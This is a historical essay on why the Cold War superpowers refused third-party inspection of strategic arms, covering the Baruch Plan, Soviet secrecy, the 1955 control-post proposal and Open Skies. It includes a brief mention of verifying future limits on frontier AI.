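# Why the superpowers rejected third-party inspectorates for strategic arms control

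## What would a third-party inspectorate have done, and what took its place?

Strategic arms control is the attempt by rival states to limit, by agreement, the long-range nuclear missiles, bombers and submarines they hold against each other. From 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed having a third-party inspectorate check compliance. This would be a body belonging to neither side, such as a United Nations agency, a treaty organisation or a group of neutral states. They never accepted one for these weapons. From 1972 they signed limits anyway and checked each other, at first from a distance with satellites and radars, and under the 1991 START treaty also by sending their own officials to each other's bases.

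The superpowers refused third-party inspection only for their own strategic weapons. Both backed international inspectors for other states and for some other kinds of weapon. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that states without nuclear weapons do not use their nuclear material to make bombs, and inspectors from the Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) have worked at American and Russian sites. Any explanation of the refusal has to account for these exceptions.

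The question has come up again with frontier AI, the most capable AI models of the day, which are trained with very large amounts of computing power. If the United States and China ever agree to limit it, each will want to know whether the other is complying.

### Why strategic weapons are a special case

Each superpower's safety depended on enough of its weapons surviving a nuclear attack for it to strike back. *The Purposes of Arms Control* explains that large land-based missiles make good targets for other large land-based missiles, while submarines are hard to attack. Submarines are safe largely because the enemy cannot find them.

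An on-site inspection is a visit by foreign or international officials to a place where a state may make, keep or test items limited by a treaty. The visitors may learn more than they need to judge compliance, such as a site's weak points or the design of a permitted weapon. This surplus is called collateral information, and it can have military value. Woolf (2011), in *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a guide written for the US Congress, notes that data on weapon characteristics a treaty does not limit may help in assessing an adversary's forces but not its compliance. The transparency–security trade-off is the problem that access sufficient to prove compliance may also reveal enough to endanger the inspected state.

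The trade-off is milder where a state has promised to hold none of the weapons. It may still have industrial secrets to protect, but it has no permitted arsenal for a visitor to study. Strategic treaties left both sides with large arsenals. New START, the last of them, allowed each side 1,550 warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026), and each side meant to rely on these forces in a war. In a 1985 book, SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, traced most of the problems of verification to the contradiction of two powerful states negotiating limits while working hard to keep their threats against each other credible.

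### The three jobs of an inspectorate

Monitoring means collecting information about what a state does with the things an agreement limits. Verification adds a judgement, based on that information, of whether the state is keeping the agreement. In *Witness for the Prosecution*, Ifft, a former deputy director of the American On-Site Inspection Agency, places that judgement at the political level, above the people who gather the data. A violation then requires a response. An outside body could collect the evidence, judge compliance or act on a violation, and it could do any one of these without the others.

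Evidence comes from states' declarations of what they have, from inspections, and from national technical means, which are the satellites, radars, seismometers and signal interception a state itself operates to monitor another state without that state's help. Woolf points out that governments run satellites and radars whether or not a treaty exists, because they want the intelligence anyway, whereas inspections last only as long as the treaty that provides for them.

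A compliance judgement is a decision about whether a party has broken an agreement, and the evidence does not always settle it. Woolf calls verification "almost always a matter of judgment", because treaty wording can be vague and information incomplete, and political leaders have to decide whether an ambiguous activity matters. Ifft gives an example from the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, where the English text has "debris" and the Russian has "osadki". The words differ slightly in meaning and both texts are authentic, so the two governments could argue about whether the Soviet Union had broken the treaty without disputing the facts. Partly for this reason, inspection teams under the American–Soviet treaties could report an "ambiguity" but never a "violation". A judgement might also need information that nobody could see at one site on one day.

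Responses to a violation can include a private complaint, a matching build-up, withdrawal from the treaty, sanctions or force. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, says that detecting a breach is not enough if no clear consequences follow. The obstacle for an international body is the veto, which lets any permanent member of the UN Security Council block a decision. The permanent members are the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China, so neither superpower could expect the Council to punish the other. Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American plan for international control of atomic energy in 1946, said that punishment "lies at the very heart of our present security system" and that the UN Charter allowed penalties only if all five powers concurred. Australia's foreign minister, Evatt, sent Baruch's text to his colleagues in *312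 Evatt to Chifley and Makin*.

Existing inspectorates divide the work among separate bodies. IAEA inspectors collect evidence, the agency's Board of Governors judges it, and the Security Council has the authority to act. In 2003 the Board reported North Korea's non-compliance to the UN, and when Ifft wrote, about two years later, the Security Council had still done nothing.

### Four arrangements

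An international agency is the most ambitious arrangement. According to Gallagher's *Re-thinking the Unthinkable*, the American committee that first worked out the idea in 1946 reasoned that only such an agency could safely manage technology that serves both power stations and bombs. Inspection was a small part of the plan. As summarised in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*, the agency would account for nuclear material, license and supervise its use, and run the plants that make nuclear fuel. The treaty would define violations, and no veto could shield a state that deliberately committed one. The Western draft for a nuclear test ban of April 1961 proposed a narrower version, in which an international commission would direct a wide network of control posts, with a quota of twelve to twenty inspections a year.

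On 16 April 1962, eight non-aligned countries proposed a compromise in the same test-ban talks. National observation posts would continue the monitoring, while a small commission of highly qualified scientists, possibly from non-aligned countries, would process the data and consult the states concerned about any suspicious event. A state could also invite the commission to visit the site. The Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Tenth Meeting* (1962) shows that the British and Soviet delegates both welcomed the idea eight days later but interpreted it differently. Joseph Godber, for Britain, saw in it the principle of international inspection, while Semyon Tsarapkin, for the Soviet Union, described visits that a state could invite. Neither mentioned any power to punish, which would have stayed with the states that signed.

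In bilateral inspection, each rival's own officials inspect the other's sites, with no third party. The first extensive system of such inspections on American and Soviet soil came only with the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, and START extended the practice to strategic weapons. Under START, Woolf writes, inspectors could check the declared data, visit closed bases and suspect sites, keep a permanent watch at the plants that assembled mobile missiles, and arrive at short notice to confirm how many warheads a missile carried. The two sides took doubts to a joint commission, which met in secret and could discuss classified information. New START kept such a commission, which had to meet at least twice a year, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit group.

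National technical means could also verify an agreement alone. Under the Soviet draft test ban of November 1961, each party would verify compliance using only its own detection system. During the first nuclear decade, American officials had refused to accept any limits without proof that intrusive inspections worked. Gallagher credits strategists around Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin with the argument that changed the debate. They argued that, for modest agreements, a state's own means were adequate if they could deter a militarily significant violation or detect one in time to prevent harm. In the 1972 agreements, each superpower accepted monitoring by the other's national technical means and promised not to interfere with it or conceal its forces.

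The table shows who does each job under the four arrangements. The entries for the international agency follow the 1946 scheme, and those for neutral states follow the 1962 proposal.

| Arrangement | Who collects the evidence | Who judges compliance | Who acts on a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| International agency | The agency's own staff, who also run the most dangerous plants | The agency, against violations listed in the treaty | Treaty members and the United Nations, with no veto for the violator |
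| Neutral states | National posts, which pass data to the neutral commission; the commission visits by invitation | The commission assesses the event; each government draws its own conclusion | Each government |
| Bilateral inspection | Each rival's officials on the other's territory, plus its satellites and radars | Each government, after talks in a two-sided commission | Each government |
| National technical means | Each rival's satellites, radars, seismometers and signal interception | Each government | Each government |

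Bilateral inspection was a large step beyond satellites for the people guarding the bases, but it changes only one column in the table. The two governments let foreign officers onto their missile bases, but still decided for themselves whether the other side was complying and how to respond. The United States took a similar line towards bodies in which it was a member and usually the largest contributor. Ifft reports that it generally held that such bodies should not judge compliance at all, although it welcomed their findings when these supported its own. Fear of what an inspector might see therefore cannot fully explain why the superpowers rejected third-party inspectorates, since both eventually let each other's inspectors in.

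### Timeline, 1946–2026

- 1946: On 14 June Baruch presents the American plan for an international atomic authority to the United Nations, in the speech at Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946).
- 1958: A conference of experts reports on how to detect nuclear tests and calls for inspection of doubtful events.
- 1962: On 16 April eight non-aligned states propose a commission of scientists to help check a test ban.
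- 1963: On 5 August the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain sign the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which has no inspections and leaves underground tests legal.
- 1972: The first strategic arms agreements (SALT I) rely on national technical means.
- 1987: The treaty on intermediate-range missiles brings American and Soviet inspectors to each other's territory.
- 1991: START applies bilateral inspection to strategic weapons.
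- 2010: On 8 April the United States and Russia sign New START, which keeps a simpler form of the START inspections.
- 2023: In February Russia suspends its part in New START, whose inspections had stopped in 2020 with the COVID-19 pandemic.
- 2026: On 5 February New START expires.

Nothing has replaced New START. Russia offered in September 2025 to keep to the treaty's numerical limits for one more year, without verification, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. President Trump called the offer a good idea, but his government never formally answered, and the treaty's expiry left the two countries with no legally binding limits on their strategic weapons, according to Liang's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (2026). On 19 November 2026 the American, Russian and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear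 risks. Their joint statement set out no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

For now, Washington and Moscow are back to monitoring each other from outside, on weaker terms than in 1972, because New START's ban on interfering with the other side's national technical means lapsed along with the treaty's limits.

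## Why did the Baruch Plan fail?

The commission that debated the Baruch Plan came out of a bargain between the United States and the Soviet Union. At a conference in Moscow in December 1945, the Soviet Union agreed to join the United States and Britain in proposing a United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. The General Assembly set it up on 24 January 1946 without a dissenting vote. Its task was to propose ways of ridding national armies of atomic weapons, with "effective safeguards by way of inspection and other means" to protect states that kept the rules. *The Baruch Plan: U.S. Diplomacy Enters the Nuclear Age* (Wu 1972), a study for the US Congress, describes the trade behind these terms. The American negotiators wanted the work to proceed by stages, so that each step built confidence before the next began. The Soviet negotiators wanted the commission to answer to the Security Council,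 where Moscow had a veto. Both sides got the terms they wanted, and both terms came into dispute as soon as a plan was proposed.

The two sides disagreed about four matters: what powers inspectors would have, who would own the atomic plants, when the Americans would give up their bombs, and who would punish violators. Soviet delegates shifted their position most on inspection.

### Why the American planners distrusted inspection

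The American position began with a committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, which took technical advice from a board of consultants. David Lilienthal, the head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company, led the board. The board's physicist, J. Robert Oppenheimer, had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb. He taught the other members the science and did much of the drafting. The resulting Acheson–Lilienthal report of March 1946 was the most detailed American plan for international control.

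The consultants rejected a scheme that would have let each country keep its own atomic industry, made it promise not to build bombs, and sent inspectors to check. Most of their reasons would have applied to any country.

Power stations and bombs depend on largely the same processes, and a government could divert uranium at any step, so inspectors would have to follow it from the mine onwards. This would take a very large staff. Much of what the inspectors saw would be legal in itself, so they would have to work out what the owner intended to do with the product. The consultants did not believe outsiders could do this reliably.

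An inspectorate would also have been hard to staff. Inspectors would need to know as much as the people they inspected, in a field the consultants called "essentially a living art", but good physicists were unlikely to want careers as policemen. An agency that only inspected would fall behind, and a government that found a new route to the bomb could exploit it before the inspectors understood it. The consultants also expected friction from sending so many foreigners into mines and factories, which they thought would be "as obnoxious to Americans as to any others". And as long as governments ran plants that could switch to bomb-making, each would suspect the others, and that suspicion would give them a reason to start secret programmes.

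The consultants proposed an international agency, the Atomic Development Authority, that would own the world's uranium and thorium, work the mines, and run the plants that make nuclear fuel. If only the authority may mine uranium, a national uranium mine is a violation whatever its owner means to do with the ore, so nobody has to judge intent. The violation also occurs long before there is a bomb. The consultants wanted to make compliance so easy to judge that the monitoring could be light.

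The authority would do its own research on both weapons and peaceful uses, to keep its staff up to date and attract good scientists. It would spread its plants among countries so that no state would end up with all of them if the system collapsed. A government could still seize the plants on its territory, but the consultants estimated that it would then need about a year to build enough bombs to pose a serious threat. One of them imagined a ruler who sends soldiers to throw out the authority's staff. When the other countries get no satisfactory answer about what has happened to their people, they go to war with conventional weapons and bomb the seized plant first.

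The authority would still survey raw materials on a large scale and investigate suspected secret works, perhaps after the International Court of Justice or a similar body had found the evidence sufficient. The consultants thought that a secret programme running all the way from mine to bomb would be too big to hide. James Conant, the president of Harvard, and General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, were both on Acheson's committee and thought the draft played down inspection too much. Conant considered free access for inspectors vital. Another member, John McCloy, wondered whether the plan might be a way "to alter Russia's closed society". Acheson discouraged the idea, but it was close to what Soviet leaders feared from foreign inspectors.

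The line between dangerous and safe activities depended on denaturing, an idea of Oppenheimer's. The consultants believed that adding another isotope to reactor fuel would make it very hard to use in bombs but still good for power, so the authority could leave power stations in national hands. Other scientists criticised this soon after the report came out, and Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) state in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that it is not technically possible. Without denaturing, national power stations would have held material fit for bombs, and the authority would have had to run them too, or else inspect them in the way the consultants had said could not work.

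### What Baruch changed

President Truman appointed Baruch in March 1946, largely because Congress trusted him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for other people's plan and chose his own advisers, most of them bankers. In his speech to the commission on 14 June, he kept the idea of an authority but changed its powers.

One of Baruch's advisers, a mining engineer, doubted that a single agency could manage every uranium deposit, and mining executives lobbied Baruch against international ownership. He therefore proposed "dominion" over raw materials, a looser term that let national and private mines keep operating under the authority's regulation. The authority would still own or manage the activities it judged dangerous, and would license and inspect the rest. This brought back some of the inspection that the consultants had tried to avoid. John Hancock, one of Baruch's deputies, had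 said he preferred more inspection to more ownership, and Acheson had replied that the Russians would not accept inspection as the main safeguard. Baruch now told the commission that the authority's representatives must have "adequate ingress and egress" wherever they needed to go.

Baruch's largest addition was punishment for violations. The consultants had left it out as a political matter, and when Baruch raised it with them and with Acheson's committee, they opposed it unanimously. Lilienthal granted that their plan was only a warning device, but he and Acheson argued that absolute security was unattainable. Baruch thought that a warning of three months to a year was too short for a debate in the Security Council, especially as there was no defence against the bomb, and Truman approved his version. A later American memorandum listed the serious violations, which included holding an atomic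 bomb or material fit for one, seizing the authority's plants, wilfully obstructing its work, and running a dangerous project without its licence. The Security Council would decide how to respond, and no member could veto its decision. The United States had itself insisted on a veto over enforcement when the powers drafted the UN Charter, because the administration would not let others order American troops into action.

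The order of events deliberately favoured the United States. Vannevar Bush, who had organised the government's wartime research and sat on Acheson's committee, argued that the country had sent its armies home and now relied on the bomb, while the Soviet army had stayed large, so giving up the bomb in one step would make the Soviet Union the stronger power. The committee insisted that the consultants add a passage on stages, which they did reluctantly and without a timetable. They assured American readers that the country would keep the advantage if the system broke down during the transition, because all the working plants were in the United States.

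Under Baruch's plan, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock once international control was working, and would release information only as each stage required. Control would begin with a survey of the world's raw materials, including those in the Soviet Union. Neither Baruch nor the American memoranda that followed explained at which stage the United States would dispose of its bombs. In July, less than a month after Baruch presented the plan, the United States tested atomic weapons at Bikini atoll.

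### Gromyko's answer

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied on 19 June by proposing the opposite order. States would first sign a convention banning the production and use of atomic weapons, and would destroy existing bombs within three months. At that point only the United States had any. One committee would look for ways of ensuring compliance, and another would arrange the exchange of scientific information. Each government would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would stay. Wu quotes Joseph Nogee, a historian of Soviet policy in these talks, who judged that this was no plan at all because Gromyko had deliberately kept the form of control vague.

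In July Gromyko told a committee that the Soviet Union could not accept the American proposals "either as a whole or in their separate parts". He said that inspection was irreconcilable with the sovereignty of states, that its importance was greatly exaggerated, and that the only real method of control was cooperation among the United Nations. Baruch answered in an October speech that every treaty takes away some sovereignty, and that states sign treaties freely because they gain from them.

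Each plan asked the other side to begin with a step that was hard to reverse. Once the Soviet Union had shown foreigners where its uranium was, or the United States had destroyed its bombs, neither could easily recover its position if the other then stopped cooperating.

### The cables of autumn 1946

Some of Stalin's papers are now available, and they make it clearer how Moscow handled the talks. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the historian David Holloway describes a set of cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov. On 12 October 1946, shortly before the cables began, Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation, wrote to Molotov and to Lavrentii Beria, who oversaw the Soviet bomb project. He complained that the delegation was conducting a "passive defense" and warned that its position was weak because it appeared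 to oppose the whole idea of verification and control.

Soviet leaders changed their public line within weeks. On 28 October Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary. The next day, in the General Assembly, Molotov called for a ban on atomic weapons as the most important task in disarmament, attacked the Baruch Plan as a device for keeping the American monopoly, and warned that one side's atomic bombs might meet with atomic bombs from the other, "and perhaps something else".

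Molotov's four-point proposal did not mention international control, and the Americans took advantage of this. On 7 November he suggested to Stalin that they add a fifth point calling for permanent international control within the Security Council system, with special inspection bodies. Stalin agreed two days later. He asked only that inspection of general arms reductions stay separate from atomic control, because inspection of reductions would be temporary while atomic control would be permanent.

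By November 1946 Stalin had approved permanent international inspection of atomic energy, at least on paper. The inspection bodies would have belonged to the Security Council system, where he had a veto, and Holloway's summaries of the cables don't cover what inspectors could see or how often they could come. Molotov presented the proposal as an answer to American criticism, much as Skobeltsyn had advised. Holloway cautions that Stalin and Molotov's close attention to wording does not mean they thought an agreement possible or desirable. Stalin wanted to deny Washington any political gain from its atomic monopoly, so it made sense to criticise the American plan while offering a coherent alternative.

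The diplomacy produced one agreed text, a resolution on reducing armaments. Stalin accepted an American draft as its basis, and on 14 December a committee of the General Assembly unanimously adopted the resolution with most of Molotov's changes. It urged the Security Council to speed up its work on keeping atomic weapons out of national forces, but settled none of the terms in dispute.

On 5 December Baruch asked the Atomic Energy Commission to include his proposals in the report due at the end of the year. On 30 December ten of the twelve members voted for the report, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan needed Security Council approval, so it could not proceed without Soviet consent. Baruch and his staff then resigned.

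### The Soviet inspection proposals of 1947

The Security Council could not agree on the report and sent the matter back in March 1947. Soviet delegates proposed twelve amendments and then, in June, set out their most detailed ideas on inspection. They accepted visits to declared atomic plants at definite intervals, which was more than Gromyko had accepted the summer before, but refused to let inspectors be stationed permanently in the country.

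The majority found the Soviet proposals inadequate, mainly because Soviet delegates offered almost nothing on secret sites. Inspectors who visit only declared plants cannot find undeclared ones. If the consultants were right that a government could divert material at any stage, it could also do so between periodic visits. American officials described the scheme as "concerned chiefly with bookkeeping and reports". In April 1948 the commission passed a resolution criticizing the Soviet proposals for ignoring existing technical knowledge.

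Meanwhile the majority had made its own scheme more detailed and somewhat more restrained. The commission's second report, of September 1947, contained 21 proposals on inspections, surveys and searches. Inspectors looking for hidden plants would sometimes need a warrant or special consent, and the delegates considered both national and international courts for granting it. The authority would hold nuclear material in trust for the signatories. The treaty would set how plants and stockpiles were divided among countries, because the delegates thought the question too important for world security to leave to the authority. The authority could still visit "any accessible place". Soviet delegates voted against the report, and Poland abstained.

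In May 1948 the commission reported a deadlock. The Soviet Union vetoed a Security Council resolution approving its reports that summer, and in the autumn the General Assembly endorsed the majority plan in a nonbinding resolution, by 40 votes to 6 with 4 abstentions. The talks continued until the Assembly suspended them in November 1949, after the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb in August.

### Inspection, ownership, sequence and punishment

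The table compares the two positions on each of the four disputes, and how far the Soviet side had moved between 1946 and 1948.

| Dispute | American and majority position | Soviet position | Soviet movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Resident staff, wide access, searches for hidden plants | At first incompatible with sovereignty; later, periodic visits to declared plants | Some, but little on hidden plants |
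| Ownership | The authority owns or runs dangerous plants and holds the material | Plants and material stay in national hands | None |
| Sequence | Control first, American bombs given up late | Ban and destruction first, or at least no control without them | None of substance |
| Punishment | Security Council decides, with no veto for a violator | Veto stays; each state punishes under its own laws | An offer of some majority votes inside the control body |

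Soviet objections to both inspection and international ownership came from a fear of foreigners. Foreign staff running Soviet mines and reactors would have lived in the country for years, held positions of authority, and seen far more than visiting inspectors. The consultants had turned to ownership partly to spare countries an intrusive inspectorate, but to the Soviet government ownership was more intrusive. Gromyko called it "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable" and predicted interference in the internal life of states. Wu reports an argument that such staff could have shown potential enemies what to attack and where the country was weak, which is the problem of collateral information. The transparency–security trade-off was at its most severe here, and Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any monitoring scheme that would have given the Americans enough information without seeming to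 Moscow a threat to its existence.

The quarrel over sequence would have arisen even if both governments had fully trusted the inspectors. In 1947 the delegates could not agree on what "destruction" meant. The majority wanted to take the bombs apart and put their nuclear fuel to peaceful use under international control, since the fuel was the lasting danger. A Soviet amendment called for destroying the weapons but made no provision for the fuel, and the Soviet delegate would not discuss control separately from destruction. In November 1948 officials drafting instructions for the Soviet delegation likewise considered production quotas useless without a prohibition of the weapons.

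### Stalin's bomb and the American stages

The simplest explanation for the failure is that Stalin intended to build his own bomb whatever the Americans offered. He launched a crash programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented the plan, and continued it throughout the talks. The historians cited by Zaidi and Dafoe think he was unlikely to accept any international control and describe him as opposed to foreign missions on Soviet soil. Forty years later Gromyko wrote that he was certain Stalin would not have given up building the bomb.

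That evidence is strong but incomplete. Gromyko's remark is a late recollection, and he added that Stalin understood Truman would not give up atomic weapons either. The cables are about tactics and wording, and are consistent with Stalin opposing any plan or only this one. Because the Americans never made a substantially different offer, nobody can tell which was true from the negotiating record alone.

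The Soviet Union had good reason to be suspicious of the stages. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, compared the negotiation to a card game in which the Soviet Union held only two cards, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium and thorium. The United States had a stockpile of bombs, working factories, long-range bombers and bases covering half the globe, and it was asking to see both Soviet cards before deciding whether to go on playing. Truman dismissed Wallace after Wallace publicly pressed for more cooperation with Moscow. Zaidi and Dafoe describe the early survey of raw materials as a "hidden U.S. veto", since Washington could have stopped there, having gained valuable intelligence and given up almost nothing. Truman's letter to Baruch in July 1946 would not have reassured Moscow. He wrote that the United States should not "throw away our gun" until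 it was sure that the rest of the world could not arm against it.

A fairer sequence might still have failed. Any order of steps gives one side an early advantage, and Gromyko's favored the Soviet Union. The American advantage was also smaller than Truman believed. The United States had about seven atomic bombs at the end of 1946, a figure so secret that Truman was visibly shocked when Lilienthal told him in 1947 how few there were. The stages explain why Soviet negotiators rejected Baruch's timetable, but not why they refused resident inspectors and international ownership, which they would have had to accept eventually under any timetable that led to the authority.

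### The veto and American motives

Baruch fought hardest to remove the veto over punishment for violations, but Wallace, Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann argued that this was pointless. If a great power broke the treaty, the other signatories could respond as they chose, including by going to war, and a veto could not stop them. The American delegation came close to conceding this when it noted, in its memorandum listing violations, that the UN Charter already recognises a right of self-defence against armed attack. Bernhard Bechhoefer, a State Department official who later wrote a history of the talks, thought Baruch had given the Soviet Union a chance to oppose the plan "for the wrong reason", on a matter unconnected with the substance of control.

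The veto clause had practical importance for Moscow. The Soviet Union had just lost a vote ten to none, with only Poland joining it in abstaining, and it could expect to be in the minority in the authority as well. Even so, the veto does not seem to have been the decisive obstacle. One Soviet amendment of 1947 would have let the control body decide by majority "in appropriate cases". Bechhoefer thought this could have shifted the argument from the Security Council to the powers of the authority, a less sensitive subject, but the Americans did not explore it. By the time the commission gave up in 1948, its reports were mainly about ownership and inspection, and the two sides still disagreed on both.

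American support for the plan was partly tactical, more so among some officials than others. Zaidi and Dafoe see every sign that the people who drafted the Acheson–Lilienthal report believed in it. Baruch and his team were less committed. They would accept a deal that required little of the United States but otherwise preferred no deal, because they expected the country to stay ahead in atomic weapons for decades. Groves usually predicted that the Soviet Union would take twenty years to build a bomb. When Gromyko made his counterproposal, Baruch's advisers leaked to the press that the United States could not accept it, so that they could signal refusal without being blamed for rejecting it early. By the middle of 1946 Truman had lost interest, and on Zaidi and Dafoe's account both his administration and the Soviet side kept negotiating for propaganda purposes. Shane Maddock, a historian they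 cite, goes further and suggests that Baruch designed the plan as an obvious propaganda ploy.

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure was overdetermined, meaning several causes were each enough to produce it. They rely mostly on secondary works, more American than Soviet, so the case that Washington was insincere is better documented than the case that Stalin would have refused any plan. Their conclusion is still reasonable. If Stalin would have refused regardless, American sincerity did not affect the outcome, but it matters for judging whether the United States was willing to submit to an international inspectorate.

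### Would the United States have joined its own authority?

Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act in August 1946, while the commission was debating Baruch's proposals. The Act created a category of "restricted data", chiefly about atomic weapons and the materials for them, and penalized anyone who passed such data on to help a foreign country. It also barred the government from sharing information on industrial uses with any other country until Congress declared, by joint resolution, that effective international safeguards existed. But if the Senate or Congress approved an international arrangement, its terms would override any conflicting part of the Act, and the new American atomic agency was to give it "maximum effect". The law therefore allowed the United States to join an international authority, but Congress would control each step.

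The secrecy applied even to Britain, which had taken part in the wartime bomb project. Roosevelt and Churchill had secretly agreed to continue the cooperation after the war, but in April 1946 Truman told the British that the promise covered only basic science. The Act then made it illegal to honour the agreement as the British understood it. The Baruch Plan required Congress to share far more, with a body that included the Soviet Union.

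The authority would also have taken over plants on American soil, including those at Oak Ridge and Hanford, and staffed them with people of many nationalities. Baruch's delegation had already refused international ownership of mines. The American public was wary too. In September 1945 about 70 per cent of Americans polled did not want to share the secret of the bomb. In October only 17 per cent favoured control through the Security Council, while 67 per cent liked the idea of the main powers agreeing never to use atomic bombs, which would have needed no inspectors.

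The Senate might well have approved a treaty that left the bombs in American hands for years. Two days before his speech, Baruch briefed its special committee on atomic energy, and the members seemed to welcome the plan. Carrying out all its stages would have been harder. By January 1947, according to Bechhoefer, the United States had disbanded so much of its army that Soviet acceptance of the plan would have left the country "naked". He thinks this may be why American delegates never explained the stages in detail.

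Support for a veto-free authority did not last in the Senate either. In 1948 the Foreign Relations Committee considered a proposal to remove the veto from decisions on the use of force, and took a position closer to Gromyko's than to Baruch's. It reported that all the great powers would vigorously oppose the idea because they would not let the United Nations commit their troops without their consent.

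## Why did the Soviet Union see inspectors as spies?

Soviet leaders kept refusing inspectors after their country broke the American atomic monopoly in 1949. Through the 1950s they repeatedly argued that as long as states kept their weapons, foreign inspectors would be gathering military intelligence. The Soviet Union did have secrets to protect, and American officials hoped to learn some of them.

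### What secrecy protected

A Soviet attaché in Washington could buy road maps and aerial photographs, read trade journals and follow the defence budget through Congress. An American in Moscow could do little of this. The Soviet government left cities off its public maps, including those where it designed bombs and made plutonium, and foreign diplomats needed permission to travel far from the capital. American officers still chose targets partly from photographs that German aircraft had taken during the Second World War.

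The Soviet long-range force was also much smaller than the West believed. At an air show in July 1955, the Soviet air force apparently flew the same new heavy bombers past the foreign attachés more than once. American intelligence then forecast several hundred Soviet heavy bombers by the end of the decade, and politicians spoke of a "bomber gap". In 1960 the Soviet Union had fewer than two hundred, while the United States had well over a thousand bombers able to reach Soviet territory.

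Something similar happened with missiles. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental missile, the R-7, and in October it used the same rocket to launch Sputnik, the first satellite. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, boasted that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. Some American forecasts predicted he would have hundreds by the early 1960s, and John Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. But the R-7 was a poor weapon because it needed a huge fixed launch pad, a railway to bring it there and hours of preparation. In 1961 the Soviet Union had only four operational pads outside its test range, all at Plesetsk in the north. A few American bombers could have destroyed them if the crews had known where they were.

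### Why a weak state keeps inspectors out

A weak state has at least as much reason to refuse inspection as a strong one, though its rivals tend to assume that a refusal hides strength. Under Khrushchev, the Soviet Union had few long-range missiles, and inspectors would have revealed this to Washington. The United States could then have taken a harder line in a crisis, for instance over Berlin, where Khrushchev relied on Western fear of his missiles. Inspectors would also have shown American planners which few sites to strike first.

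*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) presents a formal model of two states, one of which may arm while the other watches. The model assumes that opening up to monitoring never improves what the arming state can expect from a war or an arms race, because a monitor may discover weak points. When there is no arms agreement, the watching state concedes only what the other could gain by fighting. Opening up therefore brings the arming state a worse offer or an attack. It stays closed even though its rival already knows that it is arming, so in this model refusing inspectors is not evidence of cheating.

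Between the world wars, Britain also feared that inspectors would expose its military weakness. France wanted inspection of any limits on armies and air forces, but the British Admiralty objected that inspectors would find stocks that had "dwindled to a dangerously low level". It added that this level was tolerable only while other countries did not know of it. The First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard", and ministers feared that if France saw it, it would stop trusting Britain's promise of help against Germany. Britain was an open society by Soviet standards, so this fear of inspectors did not depend on communist ideology.

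Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered the Soviet Union's relative weakness, which might have encouraged an attack. Memoirs are often self-serving, but this admission contradicts the image of strength he had worked to create.

### Control posts, May 1955

On 10 May 1955 the Soviet delegate to the UN disarmament subcommittee in London surprised the Western governments by accepting several of their terms. Anthony Nutting, a British Foreign Office minister, listed them to Parliament a month later (Hansard, 1955). The Soviet Union agreed to ceilings of 1 to 1.5 million troops each for itself, the United States and China, and 650,000 each for Britain and France. It agreed that the ban on nuclear weapons should begin once states had made three-quarters of their conventional cuts. It also accepted, for the first time, a single international control organ whose powers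 would grow as disarmament went on.

The new idea was a network of control posts, which the organ would staff at large ports, railway junctions, main roads and airfields to give warning of a surprise attack. A pamphlet printed in New York, *Soviet Union proposes peaceful co-existence* (1955), advertised the plan on its cover as "Strict international control and inspection".

The posts suited Soviet worries about a ground invasion like Germany's in 1941. An army preparing to invade must move men and fuel through junctions and ports, where a few foreigners can watch for it without going near a weapons factory. The posts would have been much less use against bombers, which could take off from any airfield without a post. The Soviet government conceded in the proposal that a state could make atomic weapons secretly despite international control, and it offered the posts partly for that reason.

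Western governments were interested in the proposal. *The West And Soviet To Take New Look At Arms Control*, an August 1955 report in the New Zealand newspaper *The Press*, said the Americans were thinking along similar lines about an "alarm system". Nutting called the proposal an important step forward, but he told the House that "the nub of the whole question" was whether the control organ would have enough power to guarantee that states disarmed, and he could not tell whether it would.

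### Open Skies, July 1955

President Eisenhower answered with his own proposal at the Geneva summit on 21 July. The State Department's *Telegram From the Delegation at the Geneva Conference*, later published in *Foreign Relations of the United States*, includes his full statement. He said any agreement must be "completely covered by an inspection and reporting system", but admitted that American scientists knew of no way to be certain a state had eliminated its nuclear weapons. So he suggested that the United States and the Soviet Union start with a simpler step, which he called "but a beginning". Each would give the other a complete blueprint of its military establishments and let the other's aircraft photograph its territory freely.

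The idea, which became known as Open Skies, came from a panel that met at Quantico, Virginia, in June to study Soviet vulnerabilities. The panel called for free overflights and mutual inspection of bases. Two days before Eisenhower spoke, a few advisers in Paris urged him to adopt the idea, and he kept it secret from the British, the French and most of his own delegation.

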